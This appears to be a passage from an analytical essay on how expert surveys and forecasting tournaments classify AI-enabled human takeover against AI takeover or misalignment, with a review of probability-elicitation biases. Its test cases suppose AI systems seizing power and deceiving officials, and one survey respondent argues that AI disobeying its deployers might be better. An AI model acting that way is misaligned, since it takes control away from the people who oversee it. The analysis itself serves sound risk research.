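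Human takeover fits most naturally under misuse. The survey referred respondents to Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose definition of misuse clearly includes it. Karnofsky worries that AI could give enormous power to "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", with effects on the whole world that might be permanent. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, explains misuse similarly, giving the examples of terrorists with superweapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent and entrench itself forever, and billionaires who become a permanent feudal oligarchy.

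But the option itself mentioned only intentional misuse by one or more actors. Respondents who didn't look up the essay had to think of their own examples, and someone who thought first of engineered viruses may never have considered dictators. The blog post doesn't show whether respondents had dictators in mind, because its author was explaining the option to readers afterwards and had no record of what respondents pictured.

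The clause about war causes another problem, because the obvious way for a takeover to spread beyond one country is conquest. If the head of state in case 2 sends the robot army abroad, in a war that would not have happened without AI, the catastrophe counts as war and the misuse option excludes it. The same result achieved through blackmail and hacking would count as misuse. The misuse share is therefore not an upper limit on human takeover, because it leaves out takeovers achieved through such wars.

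The survey cited a 2018 text by Allan Dafoe for its war option, probably the research agenda on AI governance from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford. That agenda lists "reinforced totalitarianism" and "strategic instability" as separate risks. A respondent who followed the reference would have found human takeover described as a danger distinct from war, but the survey had no option for it.

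The word "intentional" also excludes some takeovers. If a president gradually gains total control by automating the civil service, without setting out to misuse anything, that takeover would have to go under "other".

| Case | Where it goes in the 2020 survey |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems seize power | "Superintelligence" or part 2 of "What failure looks like" |
| 2. Head of state ends elections | Misuse or war if the rule spreads worldwide, otherwise nowhere |
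| 3. Executives hide loyalties | As in case 2, though the AI's deception might suggest a misalignment scenario |
| 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | Misuse, or part 2 of "What failure looks like", if it spreads worldwide |
| 5. Weapon kills most people | Misuse or war if the survivors never recover, otherwise nowhere |

In case 4, a ruler misuses AI and then the AI takes over. The survey had a rule for choosing between misuse and war, and another for choosing among the misalignment scenarios, but none for choosing between misuse and misalignment. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive and advised readers to treat the results cautiously. The average shares add up to 100%, so confusion about case 4 could move probability from one option to another, but it is unlikely to have counted the same catastrophe twice in full.

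The 20% for "other" is harder to interpret, especially because people may assign too much or too little to a catch-all option regardless of their beliefs. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. At least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the true share for misalignment is probably above 50%. The published results are a shortened version and don't show whether anyone described a coup or a dictatorship.

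The shares also depend on who answered. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy work gave somewhat more to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to AI that optimises for the wrong thing. The difference was around 10% versus 15%. Clarke and colleagues told respondents not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the misuse figure excludes people who had given misuse little thought. Respondents' median confidence was still only 2 on a scale from 0, for random guessing, to 6, for the certainty of a fair die. Every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

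The same respondents put the chance of any AI catastrophe at a median of about 10%, which implies a roughly 1% chance of one caused by misuse. This estimate is crude because people who expect a catastrophe may have different views about its cause from those who don't. The 1% includes misuse by terrorists as well as dictators.

### What the people deploying AI wanted

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. The recipients came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and a philanthropic funder. The 44 who replied (38%) were mostly technical safety or strategy researchers.

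Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

- "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
- "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

The median answer for too little research was 20%, and the mean was about 30%. The median for AI that does not do what its deployers wanted was 30%, and the mean was about 40%. Individual answers ranged from a few percent to more than 95%.

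The question about deployers gives one of the clearest definitions of misalignment in any survey. It excludes case 2 because the head of state wanted the weapons to close the legislature, and they did. It excludes case 5 for the same reason. It clearly includes case 1, and it includes case 4 if the damage is bad enough, because the ruler did not intend to become a figurehead.

Case 3 counts as misalignment if "the people deploying them" are the officials who install the systems, but not if they are the executives who planted the loyalties. In ordinary usage the officials are the ones deploying the systems, so this figure would probably include a coup by company executives as misalignment, but not a coup by a president.

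The question about research can include human takeover, but only indirectly. Bensinger explained that respondents should compare the real future with the future of a similar world that puts a huge effort into technical safety. Such an effort might produce military robots that refuse unlawful orders, or tests that expose hidden loyalties. If it would have prevented a coup, the coup counts as a result of too little research. At least one respondent reasoned this way, listing "robust resistance to authoritarianism" among the things that a massive research effort might or might not achieve. That person gave 10% for this question and 5% for the one about deployers, but admitted to having no real idea what probability to assign.

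Even when a question is precise, respondents may answer a different one. Another respondent gave 56% for the question about deployers, but explained that this was for AI doing things that are bad for the future in general. The respondent pointed out that deployers may themselves want things that would make the future worse, in which case it might be better if the AI disobeyed. This respondent's answer to the literal question would have been about 38%. At least some of the 18-point difference presumably comes from AI that does harm on its deployers' orders, a category that would include human takeover. The answer absorbed that risk even though the question's wording excluded it. This is visible only because the respondent left a comment, and others may have read the question the same way without saying so.

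Bensinger's figures are also surprisingly high beside those from 2020. The 2020 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI of any kind, including misuse and war. Estimates for disobedient AI alone should be lower than that, but Bensinger's were higher. One reason may be that MIRI staff made up a larger share of his respondents. About 19% of those who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with about 2% in 2020, and the MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% for the question about deployers. This can't be the whole explanation, because respondents who named another employer still gave a mean of 28%.

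The answer format may have contributed. In 2020, people chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger asked for a number. Whatever the reason, subtracting the narrower figure from the broader one would give a negative probability for obedient AI, as it did with the AI Impacts questions.

### Twenty-four risks in three rounds

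*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is the largest attempt to compare AI risks by category. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's responses in between. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw the spread of everyone's ratings and the reasons given, all without names, and could change their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

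The list of risks came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 types. The types include toxic content, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody takes extra measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks most relevant here.

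| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% |

The experts rated neither human takeover nor AI takeover, so the last two rows don't show that they ranked human takeover slightly higher.

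### Power centralization is mostly about inequality

The category's full name is "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The taxonomy defines it as a concentration of "power and resources" in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, which leads to benefits being shared unfairly and society becoming more unequal. The definition does not include force, illegitimacy or permanence. The taxonomy places the category under socioeconomic and environmental harm, alongside job losses and the carbon footprint of data centres.

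The definition, read literally, still covers cases 2 and 3, since a permanent dictatorship concentrates power about as much as possible. It also covers a company that becomes very rich by selling a popular product, so an expert could give a high figure while thinking only of such a company.

The written comments suggest that many did. Saeri and colleagues published five excerpts on power centralization, chosen partly because they reflect views that several experts shared:

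- One expert noted that the ten largest companies, now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the value of the S&P 500 share index.
- Another feared that large AI companies would use their control of computing power to squeeze out start-ups.
- A third expected newly rich AI companies to buy up land and housing, which would raise the cost of living for everyone else.
- A fourth was concerned that the global south would fall further behind.
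- The remaining excerpt imagines the three largest AI companies selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance.

The surveillance example comes closest to human takeover, but nobody seizes power in it. Five excerpts can't represent all 80 experts, and some may have thought about coups without writing about them. Still, if many of them had coups in mind, it would be surprising for none of the excerpts to mention one.

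One expert described something closer to a takeover, but under disinformation. This person worried that somebody could use AI to steer the emotions of large parts of a country and so gain voting power in a democracy. The taxonomy lists disinformation, surveillance and propaganda as a form of misuse, so an expert worried about political domination could easily have found that category a better fit than unfair distribution of benefits.

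Saeri and colleagues connect power centralization with political control in discussing their results. They cite the argument that economies and states currently depend on people's labour and consent, and that strikes and votes may lose their force as AI replaces that labour and consent. This resembles the argument that a ruler with robot soldiers no longer needs human ones. But it is the researchers' own explanation for why the risk looked so persistent, and the definition the experts rated did not include it.

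### Authoritarian rule as a level of harm

The study mentions human takeover in the scale that experts used to rate every risk. The scale describes each level of harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, human rights and privacy. For democratic norms, level 4 ("severe") is a breakdown of democratic institutions and "authoritarian takeover", and level 5 ("catastrophic") is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

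Case 2, which a death threshold would exclude, can therefore count as catastrophic on political grounds alone. It may count even if it stays within one country, because the scale doesn't make clear whether "global" applies only to the collapse of democracy or also to the lock-in. The scale also separates takeover from lock-in, so a coup whose leaders might soon lose power counts only as severe. This fits the word "lasting" in the definition of human takeover, but an expert would have to decide by 2030 whether a regime only a few years old was permanent.

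However, the same scale applied to all 24 risks. An expert who expected authoritarian lock-in to come about through propaganda, autonomous weapons, or competition between countries could record it as catastrophic harm under any of those risks. The 18% for power centralization therefore doesn't include every lock-in the panel expected.

It also includes much more than lock-in. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, gives more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage and the collapse of democratic norms as examples of catastrophic harm. Financial damage is probably the easiest of these to imagine for a risk that people associate with big companies. The expert who worried about start-ups considered only money and concluded that their losses would probably be between $100 million and $10 billion, which is level 4. Someone who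 expected bigger losses could have reached level 5 without considering politics.

Saeri and colleagues recognise this weakness, noting that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to measure, and that the examples within a level may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than one million. A permanent dictatorship and a $100 billion loss get the same score, and the published average doesn't separate them.

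### One takeover under several headings

Two of the other definitions are broad enough to take in a human takeover.

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at things like deception, persuasion, political strategy and weapons development. The definition adds that the harm may come from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". The category is therefore defined to include both human and AI takeovers, and all five test cases fit it. It had the highest figure in the study.

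The definition of misalignment is less obviously broad. It covers AI that acts against "ethical standards or human goals or values", especially the goals of its designers or users. The robots in case 2 serve their user faithfully, so they are not the kind of AI it emphasizes, but they act against most people's values and almost any ethical standard. One expert commented that "a model may be aligned to its user but not to society". For anyone who took that view, the 17% for misalignment includes some AI that obeys bad people. Bensinger's wording mentions only the deployers' wishes, so it does not allow this reading.

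| Case | Categories in the Delphi study that could include it |
|---|---|
| 1. AI systems seize power | Misalignment, dangerous capabilities |
| 2. Head of state ends elections | Power centralization, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks if there is mass harm, misalignment on a broad reading |
| 3. Executives hide loyalties | Power centralization, dangerous capabilities, misalignment, security vulnerabilities |
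| 4. Ruler becomes a figurehead | Power centralization, dangerous capabilities, misalignment, loss of human agency |
| 5. Weapon kills most people | Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities |

Saeri and colleagues give two different accounts of this overlap. In a footnote, they accept that an AI that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. They say the taxonomy's compilers put each risk where it fitted best, without assuming that the categories were mutually exclusive. In the supplementary material, however, they say that the taxonomy was meant to be mutually exclusive and that this was one reason for choosing it.

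The two accounts can be reconciled because the compilers and the experts used the categories for different tasks. The compilers sorted risks that other people had already described and put each under one heading, so in that sense the categories don't overlap. The experts imagined future events and estimated them one heading at a time, so they could count the same event under several headings. Their answers for the 24 risks didn't have to add up to 100%, unlike the shares in the 2020 survey, which roughly did. Case 3 could therefore count in full under four headings, which is one reason not to add the percentages together.

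### Different experts for different risks

Experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. About 80 people rated power centralization and about 125 rated misalignment, with an unknown number rating both. So the difference between 18% for power centralization and 17% for misalignment may only show that people who study power centralization are a little more pessimistic than people who study misalignment. The difference is also tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) includes the averages for all four risks in the table.

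Specialists may also worry more than others about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues point out. A separate question helps gauge this effect, because all 272 experts saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and power centralization second with 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five. Power centralization therefore ranked high even when all the experts could vote, though they all worked on AI risk and some had put themselves forward for the study. The definitions were also the same, so a vote for power centralization could still reflect concern about inequality.

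Under pragmatic mitigations, power centralization fell from 18% to 11%, and misalignment fell by a similar amount, from about 17% to 9%. Saeri and colleagues caution that a drop may reflect how high a risk was to begin with as well as how easy it is to reduce. The figures are also hard to apply to human takeover because the scenario assumes that governments make a reasonable effort to deal with the danger, and in case 2 the government is the source of the danger. One expert raised this objection in the false information category, arguing that there was no realistic chance of states acting against what keeps some of them in power. An expert who had a presidential coup in mind would have had to decide whether the president was helping with the mitigations, and the instructions, which the researchers kept short on purpose, gave no guidance on this.

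## Does the list of categories change the probabilities people give?

None of the three category surveys gave experts an option for human takeover. This would matter less if everyone who worried about it reliably put their probability under "other" or the nearest listed category. But psychologists have found in studies since the 1970s, mostly using questions about broken-down cars and hospital patients, that people usually allow much less than they should for what a list leaves out.

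### Why won't the car start?

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, then divides each of those into more specific causes. Engineers use them for risks that nobody has enough experience to measure directly, such as a leak from a nuclear waste store. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a tree is incomplete.

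*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details. College students looked at a tree of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many of every 100 such failures each reason causes. One group saw six causes plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six plus "all other problems". All the students were told in the instructions that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

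| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Not listed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Not listed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Not listed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Not listed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

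If the students had fully allowed for the missing causes, they would have given "all other problems" 46.8% for the first short tree and 61.1% for the second. With the first tree, they moved only about a sixth of the missing probability to that category and spread the rest over the causes they could see. A second study had the same result. It also found that people who saw a short tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list can therefore lower an overall estimate as well as distort how people divide it.

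The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first short one. Those who saw the short tree should have given 44.1% to "all other problems" but gave 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing probability to "all other problems" and the students only 16%, although the groups of mechanics were very small. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully.

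In a survey that offers only misalignment, misuse and "other", human takeover is like one of the missing causes. If AI researchers behave like the mechanics, they will put less than half of the probability they would give it on a full list under "other", and some of the rest will inflate the figure for misalignment. The comparison isn't exact, because a respondent can reasonably count a dictator's coup as misuse, while a mechanic can't reasonably count an ignition fault as a battery fault.

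### The whole and its parts

One explanation for these errors, proposed in *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, or in any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the second a higher probability. Mentioning drowning can remind people of a cause they had forgotten, or make a cause they already knew about seem more important.

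The theory gives each description A an amount of support, s(A), which represents how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares A with an alternative B, the probability they give A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

People give the whole no more support than they give its parts in total when they consider the parts separately, and often less. They therefore tend to give A a higher probability when it is split into its parts, and a lower one when the alternative is split.

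In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the effect of a longer list on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. The first group gave an average of 50% to "none of the above". The second group gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

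Doctors know that appendicitis causes this kind of pain, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. They gave their catch-all category 50%, and even that was too low by the standard of the longer list. The median of 20% for "other" in the 2020 survey of AI risk scenarios therefore doesn't show that respondents allowed enough for whatever the list omitted.

In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes:

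- dying in hospital (average answer 14%)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%)
- living between one and ten years (55%)
- living longer than ten years (69%)

The four averages add up to 164%, although exactly one of the four outcomes must happen. The physicians are unlikely to have overestimated because they forgot the other outcomes, since they all know that a patient might live for five years. They seem to have given extra weight to whichever outcome the question named. Surveys that ask about each AI risk separately, as the 24-risk Delphi study did, could produce the same kind of excess even if none of their categories overlapped.

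Respondents may instead treat the question as a hint. If a survey lists human takeover, they might reasonably infer that the organisers have some reason to take it seriously. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute to the effect, but doubt that it explains all of it. They asked one group of medical students for the chance that the heart patient would survive the hospital stay, and another group for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, whereas hints should have raised both. Tversky and Koehler had also found the effect when people knew that the event they were judging had been chosen at random.

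Support theory doesn't fit all the evidence. It requires that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people give them add up to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the total can be above or below 100%. The theory also doesn't fully explain why AI researchers gave a higher median probability for catastrophe from "human inability to control" AI than for catastrophe from AI advances in general, because its inequality compares a whole with all of its parts, not with just one.

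### Starting from an even split

The number of options may also influence the probabilities people give. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people typically start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they believe. Someone with four options starts from 25% each, and someone with ten starts from 10%. They call the result partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the list divides up the possibilities.

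Fox and Clemen found this pattern in five studies, using both separate events and numerical quantities. They considered three other explanations for the fault-tree results: that listed causes come to mind more easily, that people interpret the categories differently, and that people take the list as a hint. None could fully explain what they observed.

Suppose two respondents have the same beliefs but different lists of options. The first divides 100% among misalignment, misuse and "other", and the second also has human takeover as an option. Both believe the shares are 60% for misalignment, 20% for misuse other than takeover, 10% for human takeover and 10% for everything else. The first respondent would count takeover as misuse. The table shows what each would answer if they split the 100% evenly among their options, and if they averaged that even split with their beliefs. All the numbers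 are illustrative.

| Option | Even split, three options | Even split, four options | Half and half, three options | Half and half, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 33.3% | 25% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Misuse | 33.3%, including takeover | 25% | 31.7%, including takeover | 22.5% |
| Human takeover | Not listed | 25% | Not listed | 17.5% |
| Other | 33.3% | 25% | 21.7% | 17.5% |

With an even split, adding the fourth option raises the total for misuse and takeover from 33.3% to 50%. In the more realistic half-and-half case, the total rises from 31.7% to 40%, although both respondents believe it is 30%. The probability given to misalignment falls by about four points in that case, which a reader could mistake for declining concern about rogue AI.

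Leaving human takeover off the list hides it, but listing it moves its share towards an even split of 25%. This raises the figures for small categories and lowers them for large ones. A respondent who believes takeover accounts for 10% of the danger would answer 17.5%, while one who believes it accounts for 40% would give an answer that was too low.

The 2020 survey had six options, and its five named scenarios each averaged close to 16.7%, the share each option would get in an even split. The three options involving misalignment averaged 49% in total, compared with 50% in an even split. Respondents may have spread their probability evenly across the options, or they may have had strong, conflicting opinions that cancelled out, and the averages can't distinguish the two. Still, the 49% can't be assumed to be independent of the decision to list three kinds of misalignment and one kind of misuse.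 Fischhoff and colleagues found in 1978 that presenting one branch of a fault tree as two made it seem more important.

*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a mostly successful replication of experiments on partition dependence that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. In those experiments, the wording of a question suggested how many possibilities to consider. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, so people start near one half. Asking which day will be hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, suggests seven. In the replication, the effects were weaker than in the original experiments, and two parts gave no consistent support for partition dependence.

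### Experts and unfamiliar events

Most of these experiments used students and familiar events. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, which should make surveys of specialists more reliable. But they also found it among leading experts in decision analysis, a field that includes methods for eliciting probabilities. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) considers experts who answer online or in a workbook without an interviewer, as most respondents to AI surveys do. It models each answer as a mix of the expert's real belief, an even split across the categories, and the expert's answers to earlier questions.

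It isn't obvious who counts as an expert on human takeover. The mechanics had seen many cars fail to start, but nobody has seen an AI-enabled takeover of a major state. A machine-learning researcher may know a lot about neural networks and little about coups. People who study takeovers for a living will remember to include them under "other", though they may still give extra weight to the categories the list names.

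The probabilities may also be very small, and people find those especially hard to judge. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which participants learned that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They estimated 183 deaths from botulism, which actually killed 2 people, and about 24,000 from heart disease, which killed 738,000.

The format of a question can matter even more for rare events. In a 1980 experiment by Fischhoff and MacGregor, four groups judged how deadly influenza was. One estimated how many of every 100,000 patients die, and the others answered equivalent questions, such as how many survive for each one who dies. Converted to deaths per 100,000, the answers ranged from 6 to 511, while the true figure was 1.

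An even split could have a similar effect on a question about a single catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't. Suppose someone believes the chance is 0.1% but gives the even split a weight of 10%. Their answer will be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. This calculation is also illustrative, and it doesn't show that anyone who answers 5% believes 0.1%. But a distortion of a few percentage points, which would hardly matter for a share of 40%, can be much larger than a small overall probability.

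People who give extreme odds can be overconfident. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave odds of at least a million to one that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were wrong 10% of the time. A respondent who gives a one-in-a-million chance of a permanent AI dictatorship may be similarly overconfident.

### How to measure the effect

A survey could measure how much the list changes the probability people give to human takeover by showing different lists to randomly assigned groups, as Redelmeier and colleagues did with the doctors. None of the AI surveys described so far did this. AI Impacts assigned its questions about disempowerment at random, but none of those questions named human takeover.

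Testing this would take three groups. Suppose one group saw misalignment, misuse and "other", and a second group also saw human takeover. The second group might give misalignment a lower share because people tend to divide probability evenly among the options listed. It might also do so because people who would otherwise have counted human takeovers under misalignment had a better category for them, which would be a correction. Telling the first group that misuse includes human takeover would avoid this confusion, but it would also remind them of takeover. A third group would therefore see three options, with misuse labelled "misuse, including human takeover". Comparing this group with the first would show the effect of mentioning takeover, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of listing takeover separately.

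Researchers can also try to remove the bias after people have answered. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model in which each stated probability combines a person's belief with an even split across the categories. If two questions have the same number of categories, the even split contributes the same amount to both probabilities, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

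The half-and-half respondent from the table shows how this might work for AI risks. Asked whether the cause was misalignment, yes or no, this person would answer 55%, halfway between their belief of 60% and an even split of 50%. Asked whether it was either misalignment or human takeover, they would answer 60%, halfway between 70% and 50%. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives 5 points for takeover. The same method gives 30 points for misalignment, 10 for other misuse and 5 for everything else. The four figures add up to 50, and doubling them recovers the respondent's real beliefs of 60% for misalignment, 10% for takeover, 20% for other misuse and 10% for everything else.

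This works so neatly only because the imaginary respondent always gives the even split the same weight. It also can't account for an event that neither the researchers nor the respondents thought of. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) points out that in many practical predictions the list of possible outcomes is incomplete or open to dispute.

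## What do forecasting tournaments measure, and what do they leave out?

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the vagueness of surveys, which can ask about "disempowerment" and let respondents decide what the word means. Tournament questions have to describe events that somebody can check, and for AI catastrophes organisers have mostly counted deaths. That measure works well for plagues and wars, but it leaves out a dictator who takes over without killing many people.

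### Why tournaments count deaths

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score those probabilities once they know what happened. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. This method only works if people can agree on whether the event happened.

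People might well disagree about whether a country has suffered an AI-enabled takeover. A president who uses robot soldiers to close the legislature will say that the constitution allowed it, and many supporters will believe it. Even opponents couldn't know for years whether the new regime was permanent. Deaths are easier to count, and people who blame different culprits for a catastrophe can still agree that it killed more than a tenth of the population.

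Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk in other ways. Forecasters wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, and measurable events that stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Someone who forecasts an event for 2100 may not live to see the result, and nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction.

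Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for an outcome by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It still requires a precise question. If half the forecasters think a worldwide dictatorship counts as a catastrophe and the other half don't, each has to guess both how the others read the question and how likely they think the event is.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions.

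A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. In a later report from the institute, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these median forecasts for AI:

| Event by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe due to AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction due to AI | 3% | 0.38% |

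Both thresholds are very high for a political event. Ten percent of humanity is now more than 800 million people. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so a head of state could conquer the world with a robot army, kill the same share of people, and still not cause a catastrophe by this definition.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the threshold. The median forecast for catastrophe was four times the median for extinction among experts, and nearly six times among superforecasters. Neither group's forecasts measure the probability of events below the 10% threshold, which would include most coups.

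It is also unclear which group to believe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

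### Extinction or collapse

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people to find out why the two sides disagreed so much about AI. Eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Rosenberg and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration because opponents worked together to identify evidence that would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

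In this study, an existential catastrophe was either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse required at least one of two conditions to begin before 2100 and continue for at least a million years:

- The world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars.
- Fewer than one million people are alive.

The world economy was worth about $100 trillion in 2022, so to count, a dictator would have to destroy about 99% of it, or kill nearly everyone, and prevent recovery for longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Most dictators with an obedient AI workforce would presumably want the economy to grow, so their takeovers would probably not be counted.

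The rule for attributing a catastrophe to AI was much looser. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI since 2022. This covers AI systems that follow a person's orders as well as those that disobey.

While forecasting a related question, one skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, thought this rule would probably cover a lethal virus that bad actors made with AI, and a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake expected AI to be so widespread by 2100 that it was hard to imagine a disaster on that scale, other than an asteroid strike, without a major AI component.

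An AI-enabled human takeover therefore meets the rule about causes but almost never does enough damage to count. The 20% and 0.12% figures do include other deliberate uses of AI, such as creating a plague that kills everyone. In a separate survey of the same participants, the concerned group's median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.5% through human misuse of AI, 12% through AI causing it intentionally, and 3% through AI causing it unintentionally. The skeptics' medians were 0.03%, 0.02% and 0.01%. Misuse was the smallest of the three risks for the concerned group and the largest for the skeptics.

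The definition of existential catastrophe affected at least one person's forecast during the project. A concerned participant gave a lower figure at the end after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the participant had come to see AI as less dangerous.

### Why the definition has no dystopia

The institute originally wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes extinction, collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia". A permanent world dictatorship would be an obvious example of such a dystopia.

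Josh Rosenberg explained in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* why the team dropped the dystopia option. After interviewing experts, the team had no satisfactory way to decide whether an unrecoverable dystopia had occurred. The loss of humanity's long-term potential, which is also part of Ord's definition, was even harder to judge. The team's advisers who were concerned about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

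The length of time can't have been the main obstacle, because nobody could confirm a million-year collapse in 2100 either. Unlike population and economic output, which are numbers, "dystopia" calls for a judgement, but the team relied on judgement elsewhere. Its definition of "human" includes any creature that at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would place in the genus *Homo*. A panel of political scientists could similarly decide whether the world had fallen under a lasting dictatorship, though forecasters would probably find its verdict harder to predict.

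Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the definition in the same comments, estimating that it captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He thought the economy would grow enormously after a typical takeover and that whoever was in power would keep some humans alive.

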